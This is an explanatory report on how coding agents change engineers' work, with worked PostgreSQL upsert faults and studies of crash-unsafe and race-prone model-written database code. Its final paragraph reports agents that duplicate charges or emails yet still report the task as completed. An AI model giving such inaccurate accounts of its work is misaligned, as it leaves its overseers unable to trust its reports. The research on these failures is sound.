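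### New work at Microsoft and Google

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of developers at one company, Microsoft. The researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers in August 2026 and analysed 331 answers to an optional question about what AI let people do at work that they couldn't do before. Three language models from different companies proposed themes, two researchers revised and approved them, and the models then sorted the answers. One of the researchers independently sorted 50 answers, and the results mostly matched the models'.

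Forty-five percent of the answers described doing familiar work faster. Another 36.9 percent described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and 12.4 percent described work that exists because of AI, such as directing agents or building tools for them. The rest named no specific task.

Choudhuri and colleagues report that some developers now spend much of their time testing and reviewing what agents produce. One wrote that "my time is mostly for testing and reviewing", and was looking for ways to automate the testing. These answers belong to a theme that appeared in only 2.7 percent of responses, or about nine people. However, the question was about new abilities, so the figure doesn't measure how many developers spend their days this way. Someone who reviews agents' code all day may not think of that as something AI has enabled them to do.

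About a quarter of all answers described doing work that had been beyond the person's own skill, knowledge or capacity. This work was also mostly in neighbouring areas of engineering, rather than in product management. For example, a developer who had worked only on the backend, the part of a system that users don't see, could now work on the whole system.

The clearest product work was prototyping. One developer could build a useful prototype within a few hours and get feedback from stakeholders, where previously a wireframe (a simple sketch of a screen) would have taken weeks. Prototyping falls under a theme that appeared in 7.9 percent of answers, but that theme also includes comparing technical approaches before choosing one.

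Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. The survey didn't test anyone's judgement, so this is a prediction.

At Google, AI writes most of the new code, but people are still involved in most changes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by the autumn of 2025, and that human developers review the generated code. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research but humans remain involved.

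Steering a change could take one sentence or a whole day, so the 88 percent doesn't measure how much work people still do. It also doesn't separate kinds of work, since a researcher who chooses the next experiment and an engineer who finds a bug both count as human involvement.

### How much of the new work is product management

One way to sort these activities is by the knowledge they require. Product decisions require knowledge of customers or the business, while engineering judgement requires knowing how the software works. Coordination means deciding which person or agent does what, and when.

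| Activity | Where researchers found it | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a feature's goals and limits | Park and colleagues | Product decisions, with some engineering judgement |
| Showing prototypes to stakeholders | Choudhuri and colleagues | Product decisions |
| Choosing the technical approach and the files an agent may change | Park and colleagues | Engineering judgement |
| Reading and testing an agent's output | Vella and Blincoe; Park and colleagues; Choudhuri and colleagues | Engineering judgement |
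| Correcting errors and fitting code into the existing program | Vella and Blincoe; Park and colleagues | Engineering judgement |
| Writing hooks, tests and instructions for agents | Park and colleagues; Choudhuri and colleagues | Engineering judgement |
| Running several agents at once | Park and colleagues; Choudhuri and colleagues | Coordination |

Some activities belong in more than one category. For example, somebody who knows the insurer's customers should decide that they get one email each time a claim's status changes. It takes an engineer or a very good agent to turn that decision into a test that saves a claim twice without changing its status and fails if an email goes out. Reviewing can also include a product decision, because seeing a finished feature sometimes changes people's minds about what they wanted.

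Still, product management looks like a small part of the new work. Planning makes up less than a fifth of the marked Reddit passages, and much of it is technical. At Microsoft, even the theme that includes prototyping appeared in fewer than one in twelve answers. When engineers work with agents, they mostly exercise engineering judgement, and they also do a fair amount of coordination.

The coordination may explain why so many engineers say they feel like managers. One Microsoft developer, on a team where AI writes more than 90 percent of the code, described the team as "a manager of agents". Alenezi also describes a shift from an operator using a tool to a manager leading a team. But Alenezi thinks engineers now need skills such as breaking down problems, designing workflows, reviewing code and auditing its security. Those skills are closer to a lead engineer's job than to a product manager's.

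None of the three studies measured the share of working hours spent on product decisions, and all of them could have missed some of these decisions. Vella and Blincoe didn't ask about them, Park and colleagues' participants arrived with their goals already set, and Choudhuri and colleagues asked about abilities rather than time. Engineers at companies with few product managers, such as Cursor, may well make many more product decisions than they used to. They would make these in addition to supervising agents, which is mostly a different kind of work. In the insurer's email task, the clearest product decision was what to send to customers without an email address, and the engineer left it to Ortiz.

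## How a generated upsert can be wrong and still appear to work

The strong version of the product-management argument needs something other than an engineer to establish that the code is correct. The usual counterargument is that, for some kinds of code, trying the program out can't do this. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some serious errors do not show in the behaviour that a requester tries out.
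2. The requester can't read the code, or doesn't.
3. These errors damage stored data, and the damage accumulates until somebody notices it.
4. So prompting without an audit is unsafe for code that can contain such errors.

The conclusion applies only to code that meets all three premises, so it doesn't require reading all code before running it. A badly laid out web page doesn't meet the third premise, because correcting the code corrects the page. The argument also assumes that models sometimes make the errors in question, so its strength depends on measured failure rates. The upsert is the standard example because a very short request can produce code that meets all three premises.

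### A literal translation of the request

The fictional insurer also sells policies through independent brokers. Each broker's system sends the insurer a message when a customer joins or changes their details. Ortiz asks a coding agent to "save the customer, or update them if they already exist". The agent might write this, in Python with some SQL, the language that programs use to query and change databases:

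```python
found = db.query("SELECT id FROM customers WHERE email = %s", [email])
if found:
    db.execute("UPDATE customers SET name = %s, phone = %s WHERE email = %s",
               [name, phone, email])
else:
    db.execute("INSERT INTO customers (email, name, phone) VALUES (%s, %s, %s)",
               [email, name, phone])
```

The first line looks for a row with the customer's email address. If there is one, the program updates it; otherwise it inserts a new row. This follows Ortiz's sentence almost word for word, and it works when Ortiz tries it. Ortiz saves a customer called Cleo, who appears in the list. When Ortiz changes Cleo's phone number and saves again, the list still has one Cleo, with the new number.

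Later, a broker's system sends a message about a new customer, Dev, and gets no reply because the network is slow. It can't tell whether the message arrived, so it sends the message again. The insurer's program ends up handling both copies at once, as with the double-clicked sign-up button:

1. Copy A looks for dev@example.com and finds no row.
2. Copy B looks for dev@example.com and also finds no row.
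3. Copy A inserts Dev as row 4.
4. Copy B inserts Dev as row 5.
5. The program reports success to the broker twice.

In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, wrapping the two steps in a transaction doesn't prevent this under the default settings. A database's isolation level determines how much a transaction can see of others running at the same time. PostgreSQL's default is Read Committed, where an ordinary SELECT sees only what other transactions committed (finally saved) before it began, according to the manual's chapter *Transaction Isolation*. Copy B therefore finds nothing if copy A has inserted its row but not yet committed it. At the strictest level, Serializable, the database would cancel one of the two transactions with an error, and the program would have to catch it and retry.

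The website looks up customers by email address and shows only one of Dev's two rows, so the duplicate isn't visible there. But other tables refer to customers by id. Dev's policy may belong to row 4 and Dev's first claim to row 5, in which case a claims handler who opens row 4 sees no claims. Correcting the code prevents new duplicates but leaves the old ones, and somebody has to decide which policies and claims belong together. PostgreSQL rejects a unique constraint on the email column until somebody removes the duplicates.

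### Why a demonstration misses it

This can happen every day without anyone seeing it in a demonstration. As an invented example, suppose brokers send 50,000 messages a day and 0.5 percent of them arrive twice, which makes 250 pairs. If the second copy arrives before the program has finished with the first in 10 percent of those pairs, 25 pairs overlap each day.

If every message is about a customer the insurer doesn't have yet, as when brokers first transfer their existing customers, each overlapping pair creates a duplicate, for a total of 25 a day, or 750 in a 30-day month. If only one message in ten is about a new customer, the program creates 2.5 duplicates a day, which is still about 900 a year.

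A person clicking through the feature sends each request once and sees no duplicates. Watching real messages for a while probably wouldn't reveal any either. At the higher rate, one message in 2,000 creates a duplicate, so someone who watched 20 messages would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one and would need to watch about 1,400 for a 50 percent chance.

### Other ways to store a customer twice

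The race in Ortiz's program depends on a table that lets two rows share an email address:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id    bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  email text,          -- no UNIQUE here
  name  text,
  phone text
);
```

With `email text UNIQUE`, the database would have rejected copy B's insert, though the program would still have had to handle the error.

PostgreSQL also has a single statement for upserts, `INSERT ... ON CONFLICT`. Its author names a *conflict target*, the columns whose values determine whether the row already exists. According to PostgreSQL's *INSERT*, the manual page for the command, the database raises an error if no unique index matches the target. (A unique index is the structure that the database uses to enforce a unique constraint.) This is useful, because anyone who writes `ON CONFLICT (email)` without a unique constraint on the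 email column finds out the first time the code runs. But an agent could make the error go away by naming a column that already has a unique index:

```sql
INSERT INTO customers (email, name) VALUES ('dev@example.com', 'Dev')
ON CONFLICT (id) DO UPDATE SET name = EXCLUDED.name;
```

`EXCLUDED` stands for the row that the statement tried to insert. The database generates a fresh id for each new row, so the ids never conflict, and the statement inserts another Dev row every time it runs. This fault can occur without any overlap. Ortiz could catch it by saving the same customer twice and checking the full customer list, but a page that shows one customer at a time wouldn't reveal the duplicate.

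A unique constraint on the right column can still let duplicates through when values are missing:

```sql
UNIQUE (email)   -- any number of rows may have no email address
```

Databases mark a missing value as NULL. *Constraints*, a chapter of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that two NULLs do not count as equal by default, so a unique constraint allows duplicate rows with a NULL in a constrained column. Some of the insurer's customers have no email address, and every message about one of them would add another row. The option `NULLS NOT DISTINCT` makes the database treat NULLs as equal, but that would be worse here, because all customers without an email address would count as the same customer and each message would overwrite the previous person's details. The insurer needs to identify customers by something other than email.

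### Overwriting good data

Staff can merge duplicate rows, but once a program has overwritten a value, they can recover it only from a backup or a log. For example, this upsert handles overlapping messages correctly and can still destroy data:

```sql
ON CONFLICT (email) DO UPDATE
SET name = EXCLUDED.name, phone = EXCLUDED.phone
```

Suppose each broker is a *tenant*, meaning a client that keeps its own customer records in the insurer's table and must not see or change another client's. Ana buys home insurance through one broker and car insurance through another. When the second broker's message arrives, the statement matches Ana's email address and replaces the first broker's details. Tests with a single broker won't reveal this. If a married couple share an email address, each spouse's details overwrite the other's even when both use the same broker. In PostgreSQL's manual, the example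 tables for programs with several tenants avoid the first problem by including the tenant's id in each table's key.

Blank values cause a different loss:

```sql
SET phone = EXCLUDED.phone   -- a message with no phone number erases the old one
```

If Ben gave the insurer a phone number through its website but never gave it to the broker, the broker's next message deletes it. `COALESCE(EXCLUDED.phone, customers.phone)` keeps the old number when the new one is NULL. This doesn't help if the program stores a blank as empty text, which isn't NULL. Keeping the old number may also be wrong, since Ben might have asked the broker to remove it. Ortiz is better placed than an engineer to find out what a blank means to a broker.

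The same line also lets an old message replace newer information:

```sql
SET phone = EXCLUDED.phone   -- whichever message arrives last wins
```

Ana gives the broker a new phone number with a typo and corrects it a minute later. The message with the typo fails to get through, the correction arrives, and then the broker's system retries the first message, which overwrites the correct number in the table. Ortiz doesn't see this error when testing the feature by hand, because the messages always arrive in the order Ortiz sends them.

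### Counting twice and failing in bulk

Some messages ask the program to add to a value instead of setting it. If a broker awards a customer $20 of credit, the agent might write:

```sql
DO UPDATE SET credit = customers.credit + 20
```

If the message arrives twice, the customer gets $40. This error is much more common than the race because the two copies don't need to overlap. In the invented example above, all 250 repeated messages would add the money again, so if each carried a $20 credit, the insurer would give away $5,000 a day.

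Bulk loading has its own problem. A broker might send a file every night with all the day's changes, which the program saves in one statement. If Ana changed her details twice that day, the file contains her twice:

```sql
INSERT INTO customers (email, name) VALUES
  ('ana@example.com', 'Ana'), ('ana@example.com', 'Anna')
ON CONFLICT (email) DO UPDATE SET name = EXCLUDED.name;   -- error
```

PostgreSQL doesn't allow a single upsert to affect the same row twice, so the whole statement fails, including the changes for every other customer in the file. That error is easy to see unless the program logs it and carries on, in which case the insurer loses that broker's changes for the day. People who know databases well enough to report bugs also make this mistake. In a PostgreSQL (2023) bug report, Zhou Digoal asked why a batch containing the same id three times had failed, even though a condition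 allowed only newer dates to replace older ones. The reply pointed to the repeated id.

### A corrected table and statement

A correct version depends on some facts about the brokers. Suppose Ortiz asks them and learns the following:

- Each broker gives every customer a permanent reference number.
- Each message contains the broker's whole record of the customer, with a version number that goes up after every change.
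- A blank means that the broker has never had that detail.

An engineer could then define the table like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id           bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  broker_id    bigint  NOT NULL,
  customer_ref text    NOT NULL,
  version      bigint  NOT NULL,
  name         text    NOT NULL,
  email        text,
  phone        text,
  credit       numeric NOT NULL DEFAULT 0,
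  UNIQUE (broker_id, customer_ref)
);
```

The unique constraint covers the broker and the reference number together. As PostgreSQL's *Unique Indexes* explains, an index on several columns rejects a row only if all of those columns match an existing row. Ana can therefore have rows for several brokers, but only one for each. `NOT NULL` prevents rows with missing values from bypassing the constraint. Email is now an ordinary detail that a customer can lack or share with a spouse.

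This statement saves one message, with `$1` to `$6` standing for the values in it:

```sql
INSERT INTO customers AS c
  (broker_id, customer_ref, version, name, email, phone)
VALUES ($1, $2, $3, $4, NULLIF($5, ''), NULLIF($6, ''))
ON CONFLICT (broker_id, customer_ref) DO UPDATE
SET version = EXCLUDED.version,
    name    = EXCLUDED.name,
    email   = COALESCE(EXCLUDED.email, c.email),
    phone   = COALESCE(EXCLUDED.phone, c.phone)
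WHERE c.version < EXCLUDED.version;
```

`NULLIF` turns empty text into NULL, so `COALESCE` keeps the old value. The last line skips any message that isn't newer than the stored row. For a nightly file, the program must also keep only the newest record for each customer before it runs the statement.

Credit needs separate treatment. One solution is a table of the credits that the program has already applied, with the broker's id and the message's id as its primary key (the main key of a table, which must be unique and never NULL):

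```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO applied_credits (broker_id, message_id) VALUES ($1, $2)
ON CONFLICT DO NOTHING;
-- continue only if the insert added a row
UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + 20
WHERE broker_id = $1 AND customer_ref = $3;
COMMIT;
```

When the same message arrives again, the insert adds nothing and the program skips the update. Without the transaction, a crash between the two writes would leave the credit marked as applied but the money not added. The program should also roll back the transaction if the update finds no customer, since the credit may have arrived before the message that creates the customer's row.

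### What PostgreSQL guarantees

`ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE` either inserts or updates each row. According to PostgreSQL's manual, one of these outcomes "is guaranteed, even under high concurrency", unless an unrelated error occurs. When the two copies of the message about Dev arrive together, both try to insert a row with the same broker and reference number. The unique index makes copy B wait until copy A's transaction ends. If A commits, B goes to its update branch, even though A's row didn't exist when B began, and changes nothing because the versions are equal. If A fails, B inserts Dev. The table ends up with one row for Dev in both cases.

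Other statements that look like upserts don't have this guarantee. `MERGE`, the SQL standard's command for this purpose, can fail with a uniqueness error if another transaction inserts the same row concurrently. The PostgreSQL wiki's *UPSERT* page, which the database's developers wrote while building `ON CONFLICT`, notes that users of other databases often wrongly assume `MERGE` is safe. It also describes common hand-written upserts that "fall down in the face of concurrent operation". Before PostgreSQL had `ON CONFLICT`, a correct upsert had to try an insert, try an update if that failed, and repeat until one of them worked.

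### What PostgreSQL leaves to the author

PostgreSQL's guarantee covers whether the statement inserts or updates, not whether the author chose the right key or the right values to keep. An upsert can therefore have any of the overwriting faults above, such as replacing one broker's record of Ana with another's, and still work as documented.

The update branch also applies only to the conflict target named in the statement. If the insurer later adds a rule that no two of a broker's customers may share an email address, a message that breaks the rule will cause an error instead of an update. Noh reported this as a fault in PostgreSQL in *BUG #18279*. Running several upserts in parallel on a table with a primary key and a second unique index almost always caused duplicate-key errors, and sometimes deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other and none can continue. The reply on the PostgreSQL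 (2024) mailing list began "This is not a bug" and pointed out that the statements named only the id as the conflict target.

Fixes can also interfere with each other. The corrected statement ignores old messages, which is safe because every message contains the whole record. If brokers sent only the details that had changed, a delayed message might contain the only copy of Ana's new address, and the version check would discard it. The program would then need a version number for each detail, or a way to put messages back in order before applying them.

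The surrounding program must also handle the upsert's results and failures correctly. When the version check rejects a message, a statement that asks for the saved row with `RETURNING` gets nothing back, and a carelessly written program might treat that as a failure and retry the message. PostgreSQL 19, released in November, added an option that returns the existing row on conflict without updating it (PostgreSQL, 2026). Upserts can also fail unexpectedly while an administrator rebuilds a unique index on a live database, so the program needs to retry them.

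Some invariants can't be expressed as a unique constraint. Suppose the insurer limits the total credit of all customers at one address to $100. A `CHECK` constraint can't reliably enforce this limit, because PostgreSQL supports `CHECK` only for conditions within a single row. According to the manual, a check that refers to other rows "may appear to work in simple tests" and still fail to keep the data valid. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) argue that databases should be able to enforce such rules themselves, because people increasingly generate code for one task and then throw it away.

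Ortiz could get some of this by writing a better request. "Make sure nothing goes wrong if the same message arrives twice" would probably lead a good model to write code that uses a unique constraint and records which credits it has applied. But that request leaves out what a blank means and that brokers must not share records, so the model would have to ask or work it out from the brokers' documentation. As with the password reset, Ortiz would also have to know what to ask for.

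### The same fault in code that people wrote

Programmers were making the select-then-insert mistake long before language models wrote code, and popular tools had it built in. In Rails, a framework for building websites in the Ruby programming language, a developer can write one line declaring that each user's email address must be unique. Rails then checks for an existing user with a SELECT and, if it finds none, runs an INSERT. Prior (2013), in *The Perils of Uniqueness Validations*, notes that this "works great in development". According to kevin.burke.dev's *Weird Tricks to Write Faster, More Correct Database Queries*, Rails puts the two steps in a transaction, but that doesn't prevent the race at the default isolation level.

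In *Feral Concurrency Control*, Bailis and colleagues (2015) studied how much programmers relied on such checks, which they call "feral" because the checks run in the application, outside the database's own controls. According to The Morning Paper's 2015 summary, they examined 67 open-source Rails applications. Validations, which are checks like the one on the email address, were 13.6 times as common as transactions, and uniqueness was the second most common kind of validation. The researchers found no sign that any of the applications had changed the database's default isolation level.

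About 87 percent of the uses of built-in validations stayed correct when several requests inserted records at once, since checking that a name isn't blank, for instance, doesn't depend on any other row. Uniqueness checks, however, could let duplicates through. In a stress test, Rails's check cut duplicates to roughly a tenth of the number without it, but about 700 still got through. The test deliberately created many collisions, so it doesn't show how many duplicates real websites accumulate. Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that the checks may be good enough for applications with little simultaneous traffic.

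Related errors have cost companies money. Qiu, Shao and colleagues (2022) collected 157 races between requests in open-source web applications in several languages. They illustrate the harm with Starbucks gift card balances that customers could transfer twice, Instacart coupons they could redeem twice, and the bankruptcy of Flexcoin after attackers overdrew its wallets.

Engineers can also get an upsert wrong, so it would be unfair to compare generated code with perfect human code. Rails's documentation warned that its uniqueness check could admit duplicates, and many developers evidently used it without adding a database constraint. But those developers could read the warning and understand the fix, and so could a colleague reviewing their code. If Ortiz requests the upsert and nobody audits it, nobody who would recognise the fault sees the code.

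PostgreSQL's developers faced a similar problem this year. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) describes a feature for changing part of a record's time span, using the example of a racing driver's contract that runs from 2007 to 2013. One session changes the team for the first three years to Ferrari while a second tries to change the team for 2011 to Williams. The second session waits for the first to finish, then finds no matching row, because the first has split the contract into two rows, and the row covering 2011 didn't exist when the second session's statement began. The second session reports zero updated rows without an error, and the change to Williams is lost.

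The feature's documentation already described this problem and a workaround that required users to run a separate locking query first. The developers had also written 597 lines of tests for simultaneous use. Peter Eisentraut, one of the developers, still withdrew the feature in September, saying it was not "a convincing feature with that limitation".

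## Measured failures in generated database code

The upsert example shows what can go wrong in generated code, but not how often. In autumn 2026, researchers measured several closely related faults. The largest study did this by crashing generated programs halfway through execution.

### A refund that happens twice

Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026), in *Safe by Accident*, describe a function that a model wrote to refund orders in an online shop. A simplified function with the same fault looks like this:

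```python
def refund(conn, order_id):
    customer, total, status = conn.execute(
        "SELECT customer_id, total, status FROM orders WHERE id = ?",
        [order_id]).fetchone()
    if status != "paid":
        return
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
                 [total, customer])
    # the server restarts here
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
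                 [order_id])
    conn.commit()
```

The caller opens the database connection, `conn`, and passes it in. The function gives the customer credit, marks the order as refunded and saves both changes with `commit()`. It does nothing if the order is no longer marked "paid", so repeating a refund request is harmless.

If the server restarts between the two updates and somebody reruns the unfinished job, the result depends on how the caller opened the connection. By default, sqlite3, Python's built-in library for SQLite, opens a transaction before the first write and keeps it open until `commit()`. The restart then discards the uncommitted transaction, including the credit, and the second run starts from clean data.

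In autocommit mode, the database saves each write at once unless the code opens a transaction itself. The credit survives the restart while the order still has the status "paid", so the second run adds the credit again. For an order of 50:

| | Before | After the crash | After the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default mode | credit 0, order paid | credit 0, order paid | credit 50, order refunded |
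| Autocommit mode | credit 0, order paid | credit 50, order paid | credit 100, order refunded |

Mahmud and colleagues call this function "safe by accident", because its safety comes from a setting that the code neither chooses nor mentions.

Both modes are common. Django, a popular Python web framework, uses autocommit by default, according to the *Database transactions* page of its manual, although Python's standard for database libraries requires it to be off initially. The usual library for connecting Python to PostgreSQL opens transactions implicitly, as sqlite3 does. An engineer who moves the refund function from a script into a Django site could therefore remove its protection without changing its logic, unless the site uses Django's option to wrap every web request in a transaction.

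### How the crash test works

The researchers wrote 24 tasks that a developer might give a coding assistant, such as transferring money, importing customers from a file or sending queued emails. Nineteen use a database, and five use only files. Eight of the database tasks also do something outside the database, such as sending an email. Each prompt gives the data layout and the business rule but doesn't mention crashes.

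Mahmud and colleagues ran six of the ten models on their own hardware. These "local models" were small coding models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They reached the other four, which they call the "API models", through online services. These were Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered every version of every task ten times, which produced 9,100 solutions.

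A test program ran each solution normally and kept those that worked. It then found the points where the solution was about to change something, for example by writing to the database, saving a file or sending an email. At each point it crashed the solution, ran it again from the start and examined the data. It did all this in both transaction modes, for a total of 202,401 scenarios, and sorted the solutions into three classes:

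- *Unsafe* code leaves the data half-updated after some crash, even in the default mode.
- *Safe by accident* code never does this in the default mode but does in autocommit mode.
- *Safe by design* code never does it in either mode.

The researchers mostly counted repeated actions, such as sending the same email twice, as a separate fault. For eight tasks whose purpose includes finishing interrupted work, they also counted code that repeated an action as unsafe.

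Two people checked 48 of the verdicts by hand without seeing the program's answers, and agreed with the program on 43. The five disagreements were about how to apply the rules, such as whether a leftover file that nothing refers to counts as damage.

### Safety that comes from the library

With the plain prompt, the models wrote 1,092 working solutions that never left the database half-updated after a crash in the default mode. In autocommit mode, 54 percent of these solutions did leave it half-updated after a crash, with rates of 65 percent for the local models and 44 percent for the API models. The 95 percent interval for the overall rate is wide, from 41 to 66 percent, because there were only 19 database tasks, but the effect appeared in every model's code.

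Claude Sonnet 5 was the safest model in the default mode, where 7 percent of its database solutions were unsafe. In autocommit mode, 31 percent were unsafe. Both figures are for the same code, so a difficult task or a badly worded prompt can't explain the increase.

Results on some everyday tasks were much worse than the average. No working refund function was unsafe in the default mode, but 74 percent were safe only by accident. The task most like handling the insurer's nightly files from brokers was importing customers from a file. Of the working solutions to that task, 9 percent were unsafe and 91 percent were safe only by accident, so none were safe by design.

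### Why a `with conn:` block misleads a reader

About 12 percent of the working database solutions put their writes in a block like this:

```python
with conn:
    conn.execute("UPDATE customers SET credit = credit + ? WHERE id = ?",
                 [total, customer])
    conn.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded' WHERE id = ?",
                 [order_id])
```

According to Python's documentation, `with conn:` commits the open transaction at the end of the block, or rolls it back after an error. It does not start a transaction, and if none is open it does nothing. A reader will assume that it does start one, because `with` in Python usually sets something up at the start of a block and cleans it up at the end. For example, `with open("claims.txt")` opens a file and closes it afterwards.

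In the default mode, the library opens a transaction at the first update, so the block behaves as it appears to. In autocommit mode, nothing opens a transaction, so the database saves the credit immediately and cannot roll it back if the next update fails.

Of the solutions with this block, 73 percent were safe by accident. Another 70 percent of the working database code had no transaction control. Of that code, 42 percent was safe by accident and 37 percent was unsafe outright. The remaining solutions, about a fifth, started their own transaction with the SQL command `BEGIN`, and none of them was safe by accident. Adding `conn.execute("BEGIN")` before the first update would correct the refund function in both modes. However, SQLite doesn't allow nested transactions, so a function that might run inside its caller's transaction should check for one first.

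Mahmud and colleagues think code reviewers are unlikely to notice the problem with `with conn:`. That seems plausible, but they didn't test any reviewers.

### What a transaction can't undo

In the forgiving default mode, crashes also left data half-updated in 26 percent of the API models' working solutions and half of the local models'. These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. On tasks that used only a database, 8 percent of working code was unsafe, because the library's hidden transaction covered most mistakes. The figure was 60 percent on tasks that also did something outside the database and 68 percent on file tasks.

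One task involved a program that sends queued emails and records each one as sent. If the program crashes after sending an email but before recording it, the next run sends the email again, and no database transaction can undo the first send. According to the task's prompt, the email service accepts an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise and ignore a repeated request. Using the key to prevent duplicates takes one extra argument in the code, but many solutions left it out.

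To meet the study's strictest measure, a solution must work in both modes, and a second run after any crash must finish the job exactly once. Among working solutions, only 7 percent of those from local models and 33 percent of those from API models met it. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 60 percent.

### Asking for crash safety

The researchers repeated the tasks with one extra sentence in the prompt. One version said that the code would run in production. Another asked the model to keep the data consistent if the program crashed midway and to make it safe to run again. A third, for database tasks only, said that the connection was in autocommit mode. The table gives the share of working database code that was unsafe in autocommit mode:

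| Sentence added to the prompt | Local models | API models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |
| Keep data consistent after a crash, and make re-running safe | 52% | 27% |

The request for crash safety also helped in the default mode. With it, 6 percent of the API models' working code was still unsafe across all 24 tasks, compared with 37 percent for the local models. The share of working code that repeated actions fell from 18 to 0.3 percent for the API models, but only from 33 to 29 percent for the local models. The local models also produced slightly less working code.

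Telling the local models about autocommit made no significant difference. Their code still relied on a transaction after they were told there wouldn't be one. The API models used the information, and a control experiment on two of them suggests that they responded to its content. A similar note naming the default mode lowered their unsafe share by only 5 or 6 percentage points, and naming autocommit lowered it by a further 32.

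Gemma 4 could evidently write crash-safe code, but whether it did depended heavily on the prompt. In autocommit mode, 51 percent of its code was unsafe when the prompt only asked for crash safety, 28 percent when it only named the mode, and 2 percent when it did both.

Models can also repair unsafe code. The researchers took 265 unsafe solutions by the local models and asked all ten models to correct each one. The API models repaired 85 to 98 percent on the first attempt and 95 to 99 percent after two rounds. The best local model repaired 61 percent after two rounds, and 13 to 34 percent of the local models' repairs introduced a new kind of failure.

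The simplest prompt said that the process could be killed at any point and that testing had found the code didn't allow for this. Showing the model the specific crash that the code failed to handle raised the success rate by only 3 points on average. Someone who can't read code could send the simplest prompt if they knew to mention crashes. However, every solution in this experiment was unsafe, so we don't know what a model would do if it got the same prompt about code that was already correct.

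The study covers only one default in one library, so other databases could have quite different rates. The models wrote each solution in a single answer, without tools. A coding agent that runs tests might do better, although a test in the default mode would also pass code that is safe only because of the library's transaction. None of the ten models was in the top tier, even though Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both available by then, and the best current models may well write unsafe code less often. The study also has no human baseline. Human programmers may rely on the same default without noticing, as many Rails developers relied on a uniqueness check that allowed duplicates.

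### Rules missing from the schema

A crash can interrupt any program, so a model could in principle guard against it without being told. Business rules are harder, because they may not appear anywhere the model can see. Kalumin and Deshpande tested this with a database for a university and six rules that its schema (the definition of its tables) didn't declare:

- Two rules required every person's id and email address to be unique across three separate tables of people.
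- Two more did the same for the ids and names of course content.
- One allowed each instructor at most five advisees.
- One required everyone with the same role to have the same access profile.

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra wrote SQL for one specific change per rule, five times each, for a total of 60 statements. All 60 were plain inserts or updates with no checks, so each would have broken its rule if the existing data conflicted.

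This is weak evidence about the models' competence, because nobody could infer a limit of five advisees from the table layout, and a human programmer given the same request would probably have written the same statement. But the models also failed to check that ids were unique, a requirement that is easier to guess.

The researchers then ran another 60 trials with all six rules in the prompt. This time 40 of the answers added a condition to the write, which for the advisee limit might look like this:

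```sql
UPDATE student SET advisor_id = 12
WHERE student_id = 901
  AND (SELECT count(*) FROM student WHERE advisor_id = 12) < 5;
```

If instructor 12 already has five advisees, the database changes no rows and reports no error. This keeps the sixth advisee out, at least when nobody else is writing to the database at the same time. But the program has to check how many rows changed, or it will wrongly report to the student that they have an advisor.

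Fifteen answers checked the rule and raised an error if the change would break it, which is much easier to notice. Four had no guard, even though the prompt included the rule, and one was empty.

### Why check-then-write still races

Most of the guarded statements have the same weakness as Ortiz's upsert, which looked for a customer before inserting one. Suppose instructor 12 has four advisees and two students ask for the same instructor at once:

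1. Request A counts four advisees.
2. Request B also counts four, because A hasn't committed its change.
3. A assigns its student, who becomes the fifth advisee.
4. B assigns a different student, who becomes the sixth.

The two requests update different rows, so neither waits for the other. A unique constraint can't help because the rule concerns a count. PostgreSQL's Repeatable Read isolation level is stricter than the default, but it doesn't help either. The manual warns that enforcing business rules at that level is unlikely to work "without careful use of explicit locks".

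*TOKI* (2026), a paper on how AI agents store memories, reports a direct test of this kind of race on PostgreSQL 17. Two writers each checked a count and then inserted a row. Both succeeded in all 30 runs at the default isolation level and in all 30 at Repeatable Read, but never at Serializable. The writers presumably overlapped in every run, so the test shows that the database permits the race but doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

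PostgreSQL's general solution is to use Serializable isolation and retry after a failure, but only one of Kalumin and Deshpande's 60 answers did both. Some of the 15 that raised errors used locks instead. Locking a whole table against other writers prevents the race but makes them wait. One answer locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single row. Other answers locked only the instructor's row while they counted. This works if every program that assigns advisees takes the same lock first, but another answer to the same task changed the advisor without taking any lock.

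The experiment was small, and the researchers judged the SQL by reading it, without running it against overlapping requests. They also had an interest in the result, since they propose moving such rules into the database. Still, the locking problem doesn't depend on their counts, because one generated statement can't guarantee that a rule holds when other programs are free to ignore it.

### Agents that act twice

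Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied a related fault in agents' live actions rather than in the code they write. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked with simulated services that charge cards, send emails and deploy software. When a request timed out, the agent had to decide whether to retry it.

The six frontier models repeated an action in 0.5 percent of cases when it had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still on its way, the check found no sign of it, and they repeated the action in 56 percent of cases. When the network delivered one request twice, the action was repeated in 74 percent of cases. In a comparison of four models, letting every service accept idempotency keys cut duplicates from 28 to 4 percent, and the agents used the keys almost every time they could.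 In 90 percent of the cases with a duplicate, the agent still reported the task as completed.

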